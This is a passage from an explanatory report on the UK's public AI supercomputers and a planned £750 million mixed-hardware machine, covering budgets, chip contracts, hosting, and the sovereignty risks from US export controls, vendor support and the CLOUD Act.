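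2. The GPUs pass their intermediate results to an inference module, so that it doesn't have to process the papers again. For a model like Meta's Llama 3 70B, these come to about 33 gigabytes, which a 400-gigabit link like Zenith's could carry in under a second.
3. The inference module writes a plan and a program to test 200 candidate materials, 30,000 tokens in all. At 50 tokens per second, a GPU would take ten minutes. A chip ten times as fast would take one.
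4. The program runs on the spine, which simulates the candidates at 64-bit precision for 20 minutes.
5. The GPUs process the results, and the agent begins another round with better candidates.

Each round would take about 21 minutes instead of 30. The saving is only 30% because the chemist's agent spends most of its time on simulation. An agent that only reads and writes, such as one that checks the references in a legal document, would save nearly 90% of its time.

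This agent would also leave the inference module idle for 20 of the 21 minutes. To keep the module busy, the software would need work from about 20 other agents and have to switch between them without delay. DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) cites Callosum, a London start-up whose technology runs AI models across different types of chip, as an example of what such a machine needs. The plan does not say that Callosum will supply the software.

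### Budget, phases and power

| Part | Budget | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Advance purchase of new inference chips | £150 million | Contracts worth £146.8 million announced in December 2026 |
| Further specialised hardware | £250 million | Purchase planned for the second phase |
| Established hardware, the data centre and related infrastructure | £350 million | First responses from possible hosts closed in August 2026 |

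The first phase is due to open in early 2028 with the new inference chips and some additional AIRR capacity, using up to 10 megawatts. The full service would follow in the financial year 2029/30 and use 20 to 30 megawatts in total, up to six times the power supply that Isambard-AI's designers had.

The £750 million is for building the machine, and DSIT says only that it "may" add money for running costs. At a full load of 20 to 30 megawatts, electricity would cost between £39 million and £58 million a year, more than the public paid for Zenith. This assumes a price of 22p per kilowatt-hour, roughly what the fusion authority seems to expect to pay for Sunrise.

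### The roadmap and the hardware plan

The supercomputer is part of two government plans. It accounts for about two-thirds of the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, which also includes £120 million for innovation, £80 million for skills, £18 million for hardware security and up to £150 million for a venture capital fund. The plan is mainly meant to help British chip companies grow, and the supercomputer gives them a customer.

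In an earlier plan, the Compute Roadmap of July 2025, DSIT promised over £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops". The new machine would use most of that money. Another large part is for a cloud computing contract worth up to £250 million over four years, according to Find a Tender. That contract is separate from the £250 million for specialised hardware.

At Zenith's price per GPU, £750 million would buy 12,000 GPUs with about 121 exaflops, using the counting method officials appear to have used for Isambard-AI. AIRR needs about 393 more exaflops to reach its target. The chips of 2028 to 2030 would therefore have to provide more than three times as much computing per pound, and even more because the budget also has to cover the data centre. This is possible because AI chips improve quickly.

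The target also suits this machine badly because exaflops measure arithmetic, while a good inference chip's advantage may come from its memory. Officials could get closer to 420 exaflops by spending the £400 million for specialised chips on ordinary GPUs, even if researchers' agents then ran more slowly. A second target, such as the cost of a million tokens from a standard model, would remove that incentive.

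### The separate Edinburgh supercomputer

The planned machine is easy to confuse with the national supercomputer at the Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre, for which the government has also promised up to £750 million. The Edinburgh machine will replace ARCHER2 and serve mainly scientists who run large simulations, though it should also handle AI. In 2025 DSIT planned to open it in 2027 and expected its capacity to match that of the world's top five supercomputers at the time. It is not part of the AIRR expansion, and the Compute Roadmap budgets for it separately.

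Announced funding can still be withdrawn, as happened with Edinburgh's supercomputer. The technology cuts of August 2024 that probably ended Dawn's second phase also removed £800 million meant for an earlier version of the Edinburgh machine.

### How the advance purchase works

Developing an AI chip can cost hundreds of millions of pounds before the first sale. Customers want a chip that others have already used, and investors want to see customers, so a start-up with a good design can run out of money before anyone tries it.

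In an advance purchase commitment, which the government calls an "advanced market commitment", a buyer promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets an agreed standard. For example, the government might promise to buy £50 million of a start-up's servers if they run a certain model twice as fast as a GPU at the same price. If the servers fail the test, the government doesn't pay. The start-up can show the promise to investors, who still have to worry about whether the chip will work, but much less about whether anyone will buy it.

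The government first offered up to £100 million in November 2025. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2025), wrote that the government would buy chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark, but did not specify the benchmark. According to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, ministers took the idea from the purchase of Covid vaccines. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, conceded that £100 million "sounds small" compared with American and Chinese spending. The June plan raised the offer to £150 million.

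The vaccine comparison is helpful but imperfect. Vaccine trials test protection against a known disease, but a chip that passes a benchmark on this year's models can still do badly on next year's, which may be larger or work differently. A good benchmark would therefore include several kinds of model, and some that the companies had not seen in advance.

### The three winners

On 7 December 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) named the winners as Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The government expects the contracts to create 450 jobs. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) points out that the government did not publish each company's share or a delivery timetable.

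Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, makes processors that calculate with light. An optical processor can multiply 0.5 by 0.4 by sending a beam at half brightness through a filter that lets through 40% of the light, so that the beam comes out at 20% brightness. A detector collects many such beams and adds up the results. Thousands of beams can do this at once using little energy, but their brightness is hard to measure exactly. The method therefore suits inference, which can work with approximate numbers, much better than simulation.

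Fractile, which works in London and Bristol, designs chips and systems for running the largest AI models. It may need the government's help least. It raised £165 million in May 2026, and by August it had a deal to supply Anthropic and was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $6.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation*. A one-third share of the contract money would give it about £49 million, less than a third of what it raised in May. But a deal with a demanding private customer is good evidence that its chips are worth buying.

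James Dacombe founded OLIX in 2024, and it raised $220 million in early 2026, according to the government announcement *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*.

The state is now both a customer and a part-owner of Fractile and OLIX. Its Sovereign AI fund invested in OLIX in a funding round announced in August, and in Fractile in November, a month before the contracts. The investments follow the Hardware Plan, under which the fund was meant to prepare companies to supply AIRR. But they also create a conflict of interest, because a public contract can raise the value of the state's shares, and officials may hesitate to reject a chip from a company that taxpayers partly own. Publishing the benchmark and having an independent party run it would largely solve the problem.

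All three companies are British, but the rest of the specialised hardware need not be. In the June press release, the government promised to buy from "innovative startups and British firms", and RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the start-ups also had to be British. This matters more for the remaining £250 million, because foreign start-ups will also want it.

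### The search for a host

Organisations interested in hosting the machine had until 10 August 2026 to respond. The lead organisation has to be eligible for UKRI funding and have experience of running a large national computing service. That rules out a commercial data-centre company as leader, though it could join a partnership. DSIT grouped its criteria under four headings:

- **Infrastructure:** enough power, space, cooling, network capacity and security for both phases.
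- **Delivery:** experience of building and running national systems, including hardware from new suppliers.
- **Value for money:** the costs of construction, energy, staff and user support.
- **Strategic value:** training people, keeping public assets in use, sustainability and a fair spread of computing across the regions.

The schedule favours a host that already has most of what it needs. Zenith took 18 months to deliver, and there are only about 14 months between the December contracts and early 2028. A site that still needs a new building and a 10-megawatt grid connection would struggle to be ready. DSIT allows more time for security certificates, which the host may obtain as late as December 2028, months after the first users are due.

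The call was an early stage, and DSIT did not promise to choose anyone from it. It planned to question some respondents further and might then invite a shortlist to apply. The call names no bidders, and EconoTimes' report on the December contracts mentions no host.

It is unclear whether Cambridge has bid. It would have a strong case on experience, since the Research Computing Service has run Intel and AMD GPUs with the same cloud software and opened Zenith quickly. Power could be harder, because the new machine would use 14 to 21 times as much as Sunrise, and Cambridge would have to show that it could get that much by 2030. The regional criterion might also count against a university that already has two of the three AIRR machines. SAIL would have added little to a bid in August, when it was only a plan.

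### The end of DSIT

The government announced DSIT's closure on 22 July 2026, while the department was looking for a host. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. AIRR went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The culture department received telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, according to the UK government's fact sheet.

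A week later DSIT updated its call for hosts. The call still left the final choice to the technology secretary, a post that was about to disappear. The decision presumably now belongs to Jonathan Reynolds, the secretary of state at BIST.

The change of government that led to the closure could have ended the project, as the 2024 change did for other machines. The web page for DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* is now labelled as dating from Keir Starmer's government. But the new government's decision to award the chip contracts is strong evidence that it wants the machine. Narayan has also remained AI minister, which gives the project some continuity.

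DSIT had promised the contracts for the summer, but they came more than two months late. The closure may have contributed, though checking three young companies could easily have taken that long anyway. Two ministries now share the work, which is a more lasting difficulty. BIST runs AIRR, while the Cabinet Office sets AI strategy and is responsible for the AI Security Institute. The Compute Roadmap guaranteed the institute computing time, so if the machine reaches capacity, the ministries may disagree about whose users get priority.

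### Is mixed hardware worth the trouble?

The government argues that AI work is becoming more varied and that no single chip will be best at all of it. Specialised chips could also save electricity, which limits how much computing a site can hold. If a specialised chip produced three times as many tokens per unit of energy as a GPU, a 10-megawatt module of them would do the work of 30 megawatts of GPUs. Buying from more companies would give the government more bargaining power. It would also give start-ups users whose feedback could improve their next chips.

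The first difficulty is software. Each new chip needs its own compiler, maths routines and support in PyTorch, and engineers have to fix these when a new model appears. AMD has spent years catching up with Nvidia's software, and a start-up has far fewer engineers than AMD. The different chips also have to work together. In the chemist's example, the GPUs and the inference module might store their intermediate results in different formats, and a small conversion error could make the answer wrong without stopping the program.

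The cost of idle chips is easier to estimate. Spread over five years, the £400 million for specialised hardware comes to £80 million a year, so every ten percentage points of idle time wastes £8 million a year. GPUs are easier to keep busy because they can switch between training, inference and simulation. If the GPUs were busy 80% of the time and the inference modules 50%, the modules would have to do 1.6 times as much work per pound while running to match the GPUs.

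That is a reasonable hurdle for a chip with a real advantage, and the modules may be busier than that because many research tasks can wait until demand is lower. An agent could read a chemist's papers overnight, for example. A bigger danger is that a supplier fails, or drops the product as Intel dropped Dawn's GPUs. The government could protect itself by requiring each company to deposit its software and chip documentation with a third party, so that the host could at least maintain what it had bought.

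The first £150 million looks like a sensible risk. It is a fifth of the budget, and if all three chips performed poorly, the country would still get a large conventional machine. The case for the other £250 million is currently weaker, but the government could wait until researchers have used the first modules for several months and then buy more of whichever worked. However, a purchase in late 2028 would leave little time to meet the 2029/30 deadline.

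### Who would make it work

The machine will need engineers who can work out which chip suits each part of a researcher's program and check that the program still gives the same results. Employing ten engineers for each of four kinds of chip, at £100,000 a year each including overheads, would cost £4 million a year. That is very little in a £750 million project, but such engineers are scarce, and AI companies can pay them more.

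The Hardware Plan's £80 million for skills will help only indirectly. It pays for bursaries in subjects such as electrical engineering, a doctoral centre in chip design and extra support for 500 PhD students. This should produce more people who can design chips, but the plan has no separate budget for training people to run scientific programs on those chips.

SAIL could fill part of that gap, since it promises to test new technology and develop open software. Some of the skills its engineers gained would apply to any chip, such as designing a fair test, spotting subtle errors and organising a queue of jobs. Skill in tuning programs for AMD's GPUs would be useful on the new machine only if AMD wins the contract for the spine, and the company's £2 billion pledge to the UK does not guarantee that it will.

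SAIL would also compete with the Scaling Inference Lab, which already exists to try out new AI hardware. The Hardware Plan adds at least £20 million to that lab's original £50 million, and AMD supports it too, as a statement in ARIA's *Scaling Compute* shows. The Scaling Inference Lab concentrates on helping companies prove their hardware, so SAIL could be most useful by helping users. It might take 20 programs that researchers and hospitals already run on Zenith and prepare them for the new inference chips before early 2028. It would need samples from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, and AMD would have to accept a lab bearing its name helping three possible competitors.

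## How much control the United Kingdom has over these systems

### Dawn, Zenith, Sunrise and SAIL compared

The University of Cambridge runs three supercomputers built from American chips and plans to host a lab that would use more of them. In the table, "unknown" means the organisations involved have not published the answer.

| | Location | Owner | Operator | Funder | Who grants access | Chip designer | Chip factory | Software |
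|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | Cambridge | Unknown | University of Cambridge | Intel, Dell and UKRI, in unclear shares | UKRI until October 2026, now unknown | Intel | TSMC and Intel | Intel oneAPI, StackHPC's cloud software |
| Zenith | Cambridge | Unknown, probably the university | University of Cambridge | DSIT and UKRI | UKRI and the business department | AMD | TSMC | AMD ROCm, StackHPC's cloud software |
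| Sunrise | Unknown, probably a rented hall | UKAEA | University of Cambridge | Energy department | Presumably UKAEA | AMD, plus Intel for some processors | TSMC, plus Intel for some processors | AMD ROCm, StackHPC's cloud software, WEKA storage |
| SAIL (planned) | Unknown, presumably Cambridge | Unknown | University of Cambridge, as host | Unknown | Unknown | AMD | Unknown, but TSMC makes Zenith's GPUs | AMD ROCm and cloud tools |

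One British university department runs all three machines in the table. American companies designed all the GPUs, and TSMC in Taiwan made the circuits that do the arithmetic, including those in Intel's GPUs for Dawn. Dell supplied the servers for all three.

Ownership varies more. UKAEA describes itself as Sunrise's owner, but the government's press release on Zenith, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, names the suppliers but not the owner. Universities normally own equipment they buy with research grants, so Zenith very probably belongs to Cambridge. Dawn's ownership is harder to determine because Intel and Dell offered to pay for its first phase, and they may have donated the hardware or only lent it.

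Five of the eight entries in SAIL's row are unknown, because AMD has named little beyond the host and its own technology.

### Definitions of computing sovereignty

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divided compute sovereignty into three questions: how much AI computing a country has on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the AI chips. They applied these questions to nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market, and found that a country can do well on one and badly on another.

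According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the Oxford study found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large data centres, and those 132 were in only 33 countries. Only the United States and China have AI chips from domestic suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the same research. The study does not count the Cambridge machines because they are not public clouds, but its questions also apply to them.

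Other researchers care more about who runs a system. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) reduces sovereignty to operational control, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, and check and act on those decisions within local rules. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) similarly focuses on who can administer and access a system, and argues that a cloud customer may gain little from having the computers nearby.

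*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the operator's nationality matters because it gives a foreign government a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for claiming authority over a data centre abroad. The researchers examined 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with AI uses, the American-operated share of investment was 56%. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects.

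The researchers count a company as an operator if it runs a data centre or provides cloud services, but not if it only supplies hardware, so Dell's part in Zenith would not count. Sunrise is less clear. UKAEA pays Dell to host equipment that is very probably Sunrise, apparently in a building run by Equinix, and Dell and Equinix are both on the researchers' starting list of American operators. Sunrise therefore has the most obvious route for an American legal claim, although it also has the clearest public owner.

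| Question | Dawn | Zenith | Sunrise | SAIL as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it on British territory? | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Is the provider British? | Probably | Probably | The machine's owner is, the building's probably isn't | Unknown |
| Is the chip supplier British? | No | No | No | No |
| Do British staff control it day to day? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown, but the host is British |
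| Does the US have a legal hook through an operator? | None known | None known | Possibly | Unknown |

Zenith does considerably better on these tests than a rented cloud would, even though both use American chips. An Amazon data centre in London, for example, would pass only the territory test.

The remaining definitions apply to a whole country, so they cannot be used to judge whether a single machine is sovereign. For example, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defines sovereignty by a country's leverage. A July 2026 House of Lords Library briefing lists his three steps towards it: have enough of the critical inputs, especially chips; buy them from several suppliers; and eventually "build British". Zenith helps with the first two steps.

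ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's own AI programme, includes regulation and security as well as infrastructure. By that standard, a country with no supercomputer but a good regulator would have some sovereignty, and SAIL could add to Britain's by testing AI tools that regulators will have to judge.

The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* says a country needs only enough computing power, pooled with others, to make its dependence reversible, rather than full independence. Zenith and Isambard-AI, which have about 6,000 GPUs between them, could keep some essential services running on models that anyone can download, but could not replace the commercial cloud that British companies use. Britain therefore meets this standard for only a few uses, and the government has not listed them.

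Complete independence is the strictest standard, and all four cases fail it. Nearly every country would fail it too, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, because minerals, chips, networks, data and skilled people come from too many places. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies what it depends on at each layer and reduces the worst risks through alliances and a wider choice of suppliers. Their institutions' donors include Amazon, Microsoft and TSMC, which would lose business if countries became independent. But other evidence supports their argument, since even AMD relies on a Taiwanese factory.

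### A US restriction on chips and spare parts

On 12 June 2026, a US government order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. One peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to a transcript published by Westminster Brief. The models were unavailable for 19 days.

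Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order is good evidence that Washington will use these controls suddenly and against allies' citizens, but weaker evidence of a threat to Britain in particular, since Anthropic's American customers also lost access to the models.

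Installed hardware is much harder to withdraw. Anthropic could turn off access to its models in an evening because customers reached them over the internet. Zenith's GPUs are in Cambridge and run software stored there. AMD could stop them remotely only through a hidden switch. There is no public evidence of one, but AMD's firmware is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily rule it out.

If the United States banned exports of AI chips, spare parts and technical help to Britain, researchers' computing jobs would keep running that day, including any that used a downloaded model. But AMD and Dell might have to stop answering support calls and block British users from downloading their software, so Cambridge would need its own copies of all that software.

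Broken parts would become a problem over the following months. If 5% of GPUs failed each year, Zenith would lose about 29 of its 576 GPUs in the first year. Engineers could move working GPUs out of damaged nodes to fill gaps in others, which would leave 58 of the 72 nodes full after four years. Pumps, power supplies and network cards also fail, but some of these are easier to buy elsewhere.

By then the machine would be due for replacement, and having no successor would do far more harm than losing nodes. The planned £750 million supercomputer would be affected sooner, because the government has not yet bought its main hardware.

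The cheapest precaution is to stock spare GPUs. Zenith and Sunrise use the same GPU, so they could share the stock. Sixty spares would cover roughly a year of failures on both machines at the 5% rate. They would cost less than £4 million, even at Zenith's full price per GPU, which includes the servers and network. The government would have to buy them before any ban.

Afterwards it could negotiate an exemption, prioritise the most important projects and use British inference chips where they suited the work. Those chips would probably still depend on American design software and a factory in Taiwan. US export rules can also cover chips made abroad with American technology.

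### A vendor that ends support

Intel's phase-out of Dawn's GPU shows that this can happen without a political dispute. Dawn was still running two years after the phase-out was reported.

If AMD stopped supporting Zenith's GPU, the machine would keep working with the software it already had. New versions of PyTorch would stop supporting the GPU too, perhaps within a year or two, and researchers would then have trouble running the latest models. If a security flaw appeared in the driver and nobody fixed it, Cambridge might have to restrict the machine to trusted users within hours.

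British engineers could take over most of ROCm, though not the firmware. Five engineers at £100,000 each would cost £500,000 a year, and universities elsewhere with the same GPUs might share the cost. When Cambridge next buys a machine, it could require the supplier to hand over the firmware's source code if support ends.

Licences can be a bigger problem than code, because a supplier can refuse to renew a subscription. Gayton (2026) points out in *Era4 ties financial sovereignty to Britain's AI infrastructure* that Era4, a company that owns AI facilities in Britain, depends on the American manufacturer HPE in this way. Sunrise may have a similar dependence, because UKAEA lists a file system from WEKA, an American company that sells proprietary storage software. UKAEA has not published what would happen when that licence ended. At worst, it would have to move all of Sunrise's data to another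 system by the expiry date, so it should keep a second copy of important results in an open format.

### A foreign demand for data

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, a 2018 US law, applies to providers of communications and remote computing services under US jurisdiction. It lets American authorities require them to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, even if it is stored abroad.

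If a British hospital keeps its scans with an American cloud company in a London data centre, a valid American order could compel the company to produce them, because it holds the scans and its staff run the computers. Microsoft's legal director in France, Anton Carniaux, told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French citizens' data. The House of Lords Library recounts his testimony and quotes a British minister's answer from March 2026 that DSIT had made no central assessment of what the Act means for government data.

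If the hospital put the same scans on Zenith, AMD and Dell would have sold the machine but would not hold the data. An American court could order AMD to produce its own records, such as contracts and support emails, but could not get the scans from it. To get the scans, American investigators would have to ask the British authorities for help or approach the university, which has no American parent company they could pressure.

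That protection depends on how Cambridge handles repairs. If a program crashed and an engineer sent AMD a copy of the GPU's memory to find the fault, the copy might contain part of a patient's scan. A supplier with a permanent remote login would be closer to the position of a cloud provider. AMD and Dell are partners in SAIL, and their access to users' data is one of the most important unpublished terms.

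Sunrise falls between the two cases. A hosting company houses the machine, but it can't read the disks if UKAEA has encrypted them and keeps the keys. Sunrise is for fusion research, so it should hold no patient records.

A demand for data would not stop any of the systems, and the hospital might not notice it. Civo, a British competitor of the American cloud companies, notes that the Act does not require providers to tell their customers about a demand. Britain can't get a copy back once it has left, so only measures taken beforehand are useful. Cambridge could encrypt sensitive data, supervise repairs by suppliers and remove patient data from any file it sends them.

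Customers of American cloud providers can also protect themselves to some extent. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Microsoft service that lets customers keep their encryption keys elsewhere, so that Microsoft can't read the stored data. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an implicit admission that American jurisdiction still applies.

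### Is British operation enough?

Karl Havard, Era4's chief commercial officer, thinks a British owner can control foreign technology. He compares it to his American motorcycle, which he keeps in his garage and takes out when he chooses. Nick Roberts of the cloud company Rackspace also stresses who runs a system day to day and who can step in when something goes wrong, though both men work for companies that sell the kind of service they recommend.

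Recent events support their view. The Anthropic order worked because an American company was operating the models. In 2025 Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions, though Microsoft denies suspending its services to the court. Kimberley Prost, a Canadian judge there, reportedly lost Google and Amazon accounts. The US government can't give a Cambridge department such an order, and a shortage of parts would develop slowly enough for most research projects to finish.

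The best reply is that an old motorcycle can stay on the road for decades with parts from other makers, while Zenith will be out of date in about four years and only AMD designs GPUs that fit it. Khodjaev, an essayist in Uzbekistan, argues that AI sovereignty is, for most of the world, a legal fiction resting on a material dependency.

British operation protects Zenith's users well until about 2030, but it does not help secure the next machine. Whether that is enough depends on what the system is used for. *Sovereignty by design* (Feeney, 2026) proposes setting security and privacy requirements according to how sensitive each system is. Sea-ice forecasts could run almost anywhere. A system holding cancer records should have a British operator, and a military system might also need a guaranteed supply of parts.

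### Are several foreign suppliers safer than one?

Narayan, Tanner and colleagues, and Paul Calleja of Cambridge all favour a wider choice of suppliers. Narayan's view carries particular weight because the minister now attends Cabinet and works across the two departments that share AI policy, as a committee's letter in UK Parliament's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows. A second supplier guards against cancelled products, late deliveries and price rises, which are common, whereas an American embargo on Britain would be extraordinary.

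AMD, Nvidia and Intel are all subject to the United States government. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that the problem was not so much dependence on one country as "narrow supply chains or single points of failure". But Britain's supply chain is narrow too, because TSMC made the main circuits in the GPUs of Dawn, Zenith, Sunrise and Isambard-AI. An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan would delay orders from all three designers.

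Zenith also adds only limited diversity to the AI Research Resource's GPU suppliers. It has about a tenth of the GPUs that the resource now offers to applicants, with Nvidia supplying all the others, and provides about a fifth of the theoretical speed at 16 bits.

IPPR's *Locked in*, a think-tank report of November 2026, recommends diversifying by country. It notes that Washington has also asked AI companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. It argues that Britain probably couldn't control any essential part of the supply chain alone, and should pool its abilities with other middle powers until the group becomes indispensable. That would address the political risk from Washington, but it would take many years. Buying from AMD, a second American supplier, is useful now but doesn't address that risk.

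### Does the word "sovereign" mislead?

Khodjaev objects most bluntly to the word "sovereign", calling it a legal fiction. A patient told that a "sovereign" system will hold their scan may reasonably think that no foreign government has any power over it. A minister may believe that the country has dealt with a risk when it has only moved it. In *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, Saran (2026) concludes that Britain can't rely on its allies and has to build much more of the technology itself.

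The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that sovereignty is a matter of degree. It defines sovereignty as a state's ability to make deliberate choices about AI, and argues that no state can have all the control, access to the best technology and policy coherence it wants at the same time. If "sovereign" required chips designed and made domestically, even the United States would struggle to qualify, and the word would be no help in comparing Zenith with a rented cloud.

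That is a good defence of using the word for national policy, but a poor one for putting it in a lab's name. The government has not made the meaning clearer. When a peer asked in June 2026 whether "sovereign AI" meant a complete set of British hardware, software and data, the minister spoke of leverage and of technologies that other countries can't do without. A month earlier, the Commons science and technology committee had asked for one definition across the public sector. The European Commission has since proposed a common framework for assessing the sovereignty of cloud and AI services.

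SAIL's partners could avoid the problem by publishing their own complete row of the table. A hospital would find "British-operated, on American chips" much more useful than "sovereign", even though it sounds less impressive.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Some researchers would rather spend at least part of the money elsewhere. Richardson and colleagues suggest that countries that cannot avoid relying on foreign operators might invest in AI applications or training instead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the leaders in AI, adopting the technology quickly can matter more than sovereignty. The Tony Blair Institute also expects most countries to gain more from using AI widely than from competing to train the most advanced models.

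Zenith's £36 million would pay 72 engineers for five years at £100,000 a year each. Hospitals short of people to prepare slides and records might benefit more from these engineers than from free GPU hours. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, wants to use data from bodies such as the BBC and the Met Office to train a British model, for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

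The other alternative is to rent computing power. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares public facilities such as the AI Research Resource with schemes that help users pay for commercial computing, like India's vouchers. Renting gives users newer chips every year and doesn't leave the government with an ageing machine.

Owning Zenith is not clearly cheaper than renting similar GPUs, though. Over five years, its 576 GPUs could supply about 20 million GPU hours if they were busy 80% of the time. Assuming electricity costs £2 million a year, the total of £46 million comes to about £2.30 per GPU hour, leaving out some staff costs. If the GPUs were busy only half the time, the cost would be about £3.65. A government that could rent similar GPUs for £2 an hour would save about 30p per GPU hour at 80% use and £1.65 at 50%.

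The alternatives to Zenith still need computers, and for some work it matters a great deal who runs them. Lord Tarassenko's model would need a large machine to train on. Renting one from an American cloud company would make the data subject to the CLOUD Act, and the company could lose permission at short notice to serve British customers. Running Zenith also trains engineers who can judge what suppliers offer, which a voucher does not.

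For ordinary research on public data, the critics are probably right that the government should rent computing whenever it is cheaper. The case for public machines is much stronger for patients' records and for services that have to keep running during a dispute with a supplier or a foreign government. Even for these uses, a machine like Zenith is worth its price only if it stays busy, so some of the next hardware budget would be better spent on people who can help hospitals and researchers use it.
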